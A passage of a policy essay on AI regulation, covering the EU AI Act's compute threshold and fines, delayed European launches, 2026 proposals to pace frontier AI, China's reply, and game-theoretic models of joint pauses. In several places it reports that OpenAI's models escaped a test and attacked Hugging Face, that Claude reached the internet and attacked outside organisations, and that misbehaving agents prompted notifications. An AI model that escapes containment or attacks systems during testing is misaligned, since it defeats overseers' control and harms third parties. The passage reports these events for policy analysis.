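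A fixed threshold applies to the leader first and to its followers later. Mistral Large, at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, was barely over the threshold, while xAI's Grok-3 used about 42 times as many, yet both fell into the same group. More followers will cross the threshold as training gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research centre GovAI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

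The threshold can also miss a follower that trains its models efficiently. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that DeepSeek had reached frontier capability with less compute, and that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add tests of what models can do. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

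### Powers and fines

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can then make the developer's promises binding.

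A developer that breaks the rules or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small developer would not necessarily pay the maximum, but the article sets no lower maximum for small companies.

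The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that in the first requests under the Act, the office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in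 environments the models cannot escape.

People familiar with the matter said the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Both incidents happened during testing, which makes the Act harder to apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can act. The Commission could respond that a company whose models escape during internal research has failed to assess its risks properly. That argument would be stronger for a model already on sale in Europe.

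Whether the exemption covers the tests matters for any attempt to slow the leader. If it does, Europe can regulate what American companies sell but not how they do their research. If it does not, a European decision could change research in California, because a laboratory is unlikely to keep one secure testing environment for Europe and a weaker one for everybody else. Even then, research might slow only slightly, because isolating a test from the internet delays it much less than stopping the test would.

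### Late launches and the laws behind them

Some American AI products were delayed in Europe well before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compares the dates of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the data to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute.

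Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late, while it was the highest-scoring model in the world, though European developers could use the model through its API from the first day. Meta had the most delays, postponing or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

| Law | What it requires | AI delays linked to it |
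|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied since 2018 | A legal basis for using personal data, including in training | The main regulatory cause in GovAI's data |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA), 2022 | The largest platforms must open their products to competitors | Apple Intelligence in 2024; Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in 2026 |
| AI Act, 2024 | Documentation, and testing of the largest models | An OpenAI delay in 2024, on weak evidence |

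Data protection law caused trouble mainly because companies train on personal data. Images, audio and live video raised more problems than text. Britain has similar law but fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance from EU regulators on how the law applied to language models. Meta's chatbots came to WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in the EU 18 months later than in the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb said developers should make products that respect their customers' safety and privacy.

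Apple's dispute is over competition rules. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its new assistant would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software, and gave no later date. It objected that regulators wanted every rival assistant to have direct access to users' data and control over their apps. Apple had offered to build a protective layer between rival assistants and the phone, and to phase it in over 18 months, but the Commission refused. This is Apple's account, and Apple benefits if its assistant has privileges that others lack. It still planned to offer Siri AI on European Macs, so the obstacle was the rules for phones and tablets, not the AI model.

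The evidence that the AI Act has delayed model releases is weak. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reported that people had cited the Act as the reason for a delay by OpenAI, but its rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so at most OpenAI was preparing for them early. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model, though its data stop before enforcement began.

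Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a publicly released model in the EU or withheld one from it. But American export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI thinks that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation, which would be a serious problem for an aspiring "smart second mover".

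### Protection or industrial policy?

European officials present the AI Act as a way to protect the public. On this account, its strictest rules fall on American companies because they build the largest models. Critics in Washington see the act as an attempt to hold back American industry. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also complained that foreign governments were putting more pressure on American technology companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes American pressure on allies to loosen their rules.

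The critics can point out that of the seven companies the Commission had designated under the Digital Markets Act by 2024, six were American and the other was China's ByteDance. They can also point to the Commission's stated aim of making Europe a global leader in AI.

The compute threshold is a poor tool for favouring European developers. By Epoch's estimates, tripling it would have exempted both Mistral models and still covered at least ten American ones. The EU settled on the figure in 2023, before those models came out, so it could not have known exactly which developers the threshold would cover. The EU has since had the power to raise the threshold but has not done so.

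Mistral has not behaved like a company that expects to gain from strict rules. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. In a summary of their 2025 article on AI regulation, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give Mistral as an example of a company that partly captured European regulators and pushed them towards its own interests. Favouring Mistral in this way is also a kind of industrial policy, but it made the rules looser.

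The public-protection account therefore fits the AI Act better. The Digital Markets Act is a closer case, because it is meant to help competitors of the largest platforms, and most of those platforms are American. But the competitors that would gain access to the iPhone include OpenAI and Google, which are also American.

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation need not slow innovation, and that companies report smoother development when the rules are clear. If so, the AI Act could protect the public while placing little burden on American companies, but it would not work as a strategy for slowing them.

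### What a large market can demand

Lancieri and colleagues treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or look for a way around the rules. The government can then enforce the rules more strictly or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they would not accept its censorship.

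American developers can leave the European market, which limits how much Europe can demand of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes €4 billion a year in profit from European customers. If a rule costs €1 billion to follow, the developer will comply. If following it would slow the developer's research everywhere and cost €6 billion in sales lost to rivals, the developer would do better to leave Europe. A rule that also binds all its rivals costs the developer less, because none of them gains ground on the others. But each developer then has a reason to leave Europe and continue at full speed while the rest slow down.

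A company can also comply in Europe alone. When following the strictest rule everywhere is cheaper, one jurisdiction can set a standard for the world, which scholars call the *Brussels effect*. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU required them. Making phones with two kinds of port is expensive, but a company can switch off an AI feature for European users just by changing its software. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will have a strong Brussels effect, since Apple and Meta have already responded to European rules by delaying or withholding products. They expect countries to keep separate rules on matters such as training data and compute, and to cooperate only where they benefit from it.

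Countries that mostly use models built abroad have a second way to influence the developers. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, suggest that these countries work together in the international bodies that write technical standards, where each national body usually has one vote. Under the AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Hacker and colleagues concede that regulating foreign developers directly remains hard, partly because the companies know more than the regulators and can pay experts better. Standards could change how American laboratories test their models, but technical committees are unlikely to agree on a standard that substantially slows research.

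### Who gained

There is little sign that Mistral gained from the delays. GovAI counted late releases but did not track what customers did while they waited. Customers had plenty of American alternatives, since 89% of the releases in GovAI's data reached the EU on time. A European who could not use Llama 4 in April 2025 could still use models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For Mistral to win many customers from the delays, all the leading companies would have had to delay their releases at the same time.

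Mistral also pays for compliance. It might gain from American rules, though not from European ones, because European governments and companies that worry about American export controls have a reason to buy from a European supplier.

American research has not slowed either. METR's measurements show progress accelerating in 2026, while the Commission was gaining its new powers. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge the AI Act, and research might have gone even faster without it. Still, the documented effects of European law are on when models launch, and a late launch makes European followers wait longer to learn from a model without slowing the leader.

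Chinese developers could gain if European rules constrain their American competitors, as South Korean chipmakers did after the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement constrained Japanese ones. The AI Act applies to Chinese developers too, and Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025. But blocking an app does not stop Europeans from running a model's open weights, and a fine based on turnover is a weaker threat to a company that sells little in Europe. If the Commission restricted a leading American model, Europeans could readily switch to Kimi or Qwen for many tasks.

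So far this is more a risk than an observed effect. Use of Chinese models has grown in many countries, and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites Singapore, whose national AI programme is building its main model on Qwen. Singapore is outside the EU, so European law does not explain that choice. Low prices and freely available weights probably matter more.

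### Concorde

The United States was once in Europe's position. In the 1960s Britain and France were developing the supersonic airliner Concorde, and Boeing was working on a larger and faster rival with government money. Boeing's project ended when Congress stopped the funding in 1971. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms, so Concorde could fly at full speed across the Atlantic but not between New York and Los Angeles.

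Europeans suspected the ban was protectionist, but the FAA had first proposed it in 1970, when it would have applied to Boeing's aircraft too. Concorde also had other problems. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect, and the oil crisis later that year made an aircraft that burned so much fuel even harder to sell. Only British Airways and Air France flew it commercially, with seven each.

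The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land shrank Concorde's market but did not give the United States a lead in supersonic travel, because no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to replace it. Passengers crossing the country flew in slower American jets already in service. Europe does have Mistral, but restricting American models would help Mistral only with customers who would choose its models over Chinese ones.

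## The 2026 proposals to slow American AI, and China's answer

European rules have barely slowed American AI research. The most direct proposals to slow it came in 2026 from the United States, mostly from people at the companies that would have to slow down. They call it *pacing*, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than developers could. If slowing the leader helps the follower, China should have welcomed these proposals.

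### From a staff statement to principles for a law

Employees of American AI laboratories issued a statement on pacing AI development in July. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter on pacing, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

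The debate reached a much larger audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. His post accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence drew 172 million views (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

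Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

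Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because competition law may forbid some of this coordination.
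3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify it.

He wanted any slowdown by democracies to be small enough to preserve the American lead, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

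Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation. It calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and that an American safety body could block unsafe jumps.

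If the waiting period delayed only public release, Chinese developers would wait up to three months longer for a model to distill. The waiting period would slow the leader only if it also stopped a company from using the new model in its own research.

Anthropic had already slowed down a little on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. In the worked example with a six-month lag, stopping all research for six weeks would shrink the leader's lead from 6 units to about 4.6. Anthropic's lead would probably shrink less, because it delayed only one training run and better security makes theft harder. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed some internal work, "at a real competitive cost".

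### Washington's refusal and the September summit

President Trump responded to the September essay within a day. He called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Two days later he said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they built but also stressed staying ahead of China.

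Johnson was rejecting a full stop or pause, which Amodei had not proposed and calls "both infeasible and undesirable". In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, the administration later accepted a milder version of Amodei's first step. Amodei says the accord recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators.

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither government's statement commits anyone to slow down (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China,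 US to open AI ‘comm channel’*).

The next exchange was due in November, but Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the dialogue or the channel at a summit in Shenzhen that month. By early December, the status of both was unclear. Even a working channel would carry only what each government chose to report. It could help calm a crisis after an accident, but neither government could use it to verify that a laboratory had slowed down.

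### What Chinese officials and advisers said

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. Commentators in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, dismissed the proposals as a way to preserve American supremacy. Faisal attributes that accusation to the ministry, but it does not appear in the ministry's published statement.

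One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, argued that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because their lead was getting harder to keep. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the proposals a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Qi concludes that the call to slow down and Washington's refusal are both meant to contain China. Because Qi attributes the same motive to opposite choices, this conclusion is weak evidence of why Amodei called for a slowdown.

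It has more substance when applied to particular proposals. Export controls and action against distillation are meant to restrain Chinese companies, and Amodei is open about this. A speed limit in American law would not restrain them unless the US government later persuaded China to adopt one.

Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, instead complained that Washington was neglecting safety because it feared that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. That complaint could be read as an argument for pacing. He also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages.

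The most detailed reply came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post reported on the forum, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises it. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He did not want regulators to hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests.

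The panel was sympathetic to some American concerns. Its members agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that helps build its own successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. Amodei has a similar reason for wanting more time.

### Why a follower would turn down a slower leader

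Russia in 1898 and the Soviet Union in 1946 asked stronger rivals to accept limits, but China has not done the same with AI, and the terms on offer give it a good reason not to. If the leader in the worked example slowed by 20%, the gap would eventually shrink from 6 units to 4.5 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 10. If the leader also made copying a third less effective, the gap would grow to 6.7 units and the catch-up time to more than 15 months. With copying reduced that much, the leader would have to slow by about 27% to keep the gap from growing.

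In both cases the follower also advances 20% more slowly. A government that wants AI mainly for its industries and services might dislike that even if the gap narrowed. Tighter chip controls would make matters worse by slowing China's own research.

Pride may also play a part. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, describes China as one of the world's leading AI powers and no longer merely catching up. A government that says this cannot easily ask its rival to wait. In 1898, Russia's finance minister had a similar worry about asking for a pause in artillery.

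China could also welcome an American slowdown but see no advantage in saying so, because open approval from Beijing would give Johnson and Trump their best argument against one. China's public statements are therefore weaker evidence of what it wants than its behaviour would be if American companies slowed down.

### China's own proposals

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the conference as a crucial venue for presenting an alternative model of AI development. The main new institution there was WAICO, an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and concentrates on infrastructure and training for poorer countries, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese diplomats had promoted similar aims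 at a United Nations meeting in Geneva two weeks earlier, and Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI.

The table compares these plans, and the suggestions that Gao and Gong made in Hong Kong, with Amodei's.

| Subject | Amodei | Chinese officials and advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of development | Limit it so that safety work can keep up | Let evidence and the market decide |
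| Self-improving AI | Speed limits in law | Restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals |
| Safety checks | Evaluators inside each company | Strict requirements, as in civil aviation |
| Incidents | Evaluators report them; a US–China channel | Mandatory reporting, with shared definitions |
| Other countries' access | Keep export controls and stop distillation | Encourage open models and help countries build capacity |

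The two sides are closest on incidents. As a next step, Gong suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. The two sides are further apart on self-improving AI than they may appear in the table. An AI could design a much more capable successor without changing its own goals, so Gao's rule might permit what Amodei wants to slow down.

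China's proposals for open models and international training programmes would spread knowledge faster, which helps any country that is behind. None of its proposals would slow American laboratories. Its diplomacy therefore favours shortening the diffusion delay over slowing the leader.

### Foreign support for the American campaign

There is no documented evidence that China or any other foreign government has funded or organised the campaign for pacing in the United States. Its best-known supporters run the companies that would have to slow down, and Chinese state media attacked them for their support. The Stockholm Appeal of 1950, by contrast, had Soviet backing. Covert support for the American campaign is hard to rule out, but it isn't needed to explain the campaign. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation are enough to explain why the argument broke out in September.

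### Would a slowdown protect the companies that asked for it?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. Critics of regulation have similarly objected that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

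A ceiling on capability would restrict the leader first, but Amodei proposes to limit the *rate* of progress. If the law let every company improve its models by the same amount each year, a company two months behind would stay behind. The fixed costs of audits and embedded evaluators would also favour large companies.

Limits on the pace of American AI development would not apply to the free Chinese models that compete with Anthropic on price. A ban on open weights would protect the company better. Anthropic therefore has mixed interests in a slowdown, although its requests for tighter export controls and less distillation serve the company well.

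### Is a slowdown a gift to China?

The politicians who rejected pacing assumed that China would pass a slower America and that this would be a disaster. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities would count as a lead, how large that lead would have to be, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

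These are fair questions about a lead of a few months in ordinary uses of AI. They have less force if AI research starts to accelerate itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly. But Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, the United States might not be able to control it either. Winning the race would then not bring the security that supporters of the race expect.

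In its paper on 2028, Anthropic takes the opposite side. It describes two scenarios for that year and argues that democracies must lead in AI because leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Anthropic thinks democracies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. It would profit from the policies it recommends.

Jeffrey Ding argues that wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it, which is a reason to doubt the paper's emphasis. If he is right, keeping China a few months further behind in models will make little difference by 2028, except perhaps in hacking and AI research.

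#### Can America afford it?

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is in compute, where he puts it years ahead of China. He defines pacing as running research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while still selling and using AI. He also thinks a sprint may be slower than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents.

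With 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor, a leading American laboratory could match the competitor's research at equal capability and still have 71% of its own compute left for safety and security. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the competitor and increase its lead, though this leaves out copying. With the rates of copying and own research that fit Parrack's estimates, a leader that used twice as much research compute as its follower would settle about 2.8 units ahead, compared with 6 at full speed. If it had used up its original lead, it could rebuild less than half of it.

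Parrack also considers what the United States could do with the compute it did not use for research. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each country puts half a unit into research, 8.5 American units remain for everyday use against half a Chinese unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that only one American research effort needs to match China's. If four American laboratories each used half a unit, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1.

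He lists three objections to his argument:

- **China might pool its compute while American companies could not.** Four Chinese laboratories of the size in his comparison would together have more compute than the leading American one. Competition law makes this objection harder to dismiss, because American companies would need government help to do the same.
- **Export controls might fail.** This would undermine the argument most, since it depends on the compute ratio. If the leading American laboratory had only twice as much compute as its Chinese rival, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.9.
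- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 ranged from two months to eight, so a government that aimed to keep a lead of two months could not be sure it still had one.

Parrack makes a good case for a modest slowdown with working export controls. A leader would need better measurements of its rival before slowing down a lot.

### When it pays to wait

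In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two competing firms would slow down without a law to make them. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

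Suppose both firms are level with safety. They do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the risk of disaster in a race, as a constant yearly rate, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' full speed. α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race. If profits would grow by 30% a year and safety progresses at half the firms' full speed, pacing lowers profit growth by 15 percentage points. Both firms gain from pacing if the risk in a race is above 15% a year. Even then, each might race because it expects the other to. Racing stops being a stable outcome only at a higher level of risk.

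A firm that is behind has no such reason to hold back. It races, because only the most capable AI determines the risk and its own progress adds no danger as long as it stays behind. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up, so it may have to give up its lead to stay safe. If China and the United States behaved like these firms, we would expect a Chinese adviser to reject a slowdown while China was behind, and that rejection would not tell us what China would do once it caught up.

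Secrecy makes waiting less attractive because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators might therefore help American companies trust one another, but they would not tell the US government anything about a secret project in China.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, though several of their assumptions fit poorly. Their model assumes that firms have the same top speed, do not copy each other and know how large the risk is. But America has more compute, China copies America, and the two presidents speak about the danger very differently. In the model, a government that believed the risk was negligible would keep racing whatever its rival did.

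### What a leader can achieve alone

Gan assumes a 75% chance of global catastrophe if the United States races without a rival, and from there estimates the chance under other policies. If China races too, the chance is 80%. It falls to 29% if the United States pauses capability research for 12 months while continuing safety research, and to 27% if China joins the pause, so an agreement adds very little in the first year. After 12 months, however, the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%.

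These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger from the other. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it also finishes, the two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

Some rules for slowing the leader can increase the global risk. One rule in Gan's model makes researchers use a version of the AI from some months earlier instead of the newest one, which resembles a speed limit on self-improvement. It lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68% but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most towards the end of the period, when both countries' AI is most dangerous, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up. The global risk is 41% if the leader instead spreads the delay over the whole period, putting 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety. These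 results favor slowing down early and steadily, though the exact percentages deserve little trust.

### How long a joint pause can last

Gan also models an agreement in which both countries stop capability research but keep building data centres. Either could secretly restart its research. In his example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. An open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own research and the race resumes.

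A cheater therefore gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it is caught, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating has no higher expected payoff than complying if the chance of detection is at least 32%. Inspectors have to reach that chance of detection before the follower catches up, and the catch-up time shrinks during the pause because new chips make a secret project faster. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive and more expensive as the pause continues.

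| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the last column drops below 1.0, which happens after 18.9 months, even though the visible gap between them has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its research after catching a cheater, the agreement lasts 10.9 months. A verified promise by China to do as much safety research as the United States would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, because keeping it would then be safer and more valuable.

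Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. He also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that inspections do not expose military secrets. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut that chance to one in ten at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring. That would cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating.

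A stronger follower makes an agreement harder to keep. If China's own research ran at 42% of the American speed at equal capability, the agreement would last only 2.5 months. Parrack's estimates imply a speed of about 53%, which would shorten the agreement further or prevent it at this cost of monitoring.

The countries could keep the catch-up time at 12 months by extending the agreement to chips, so that neither added to its research compute during the pause. China would then have to accept its disadvantage in chips for as long as the pause lasted, and Xin had already objected in September to governance that locks in existing advantages.
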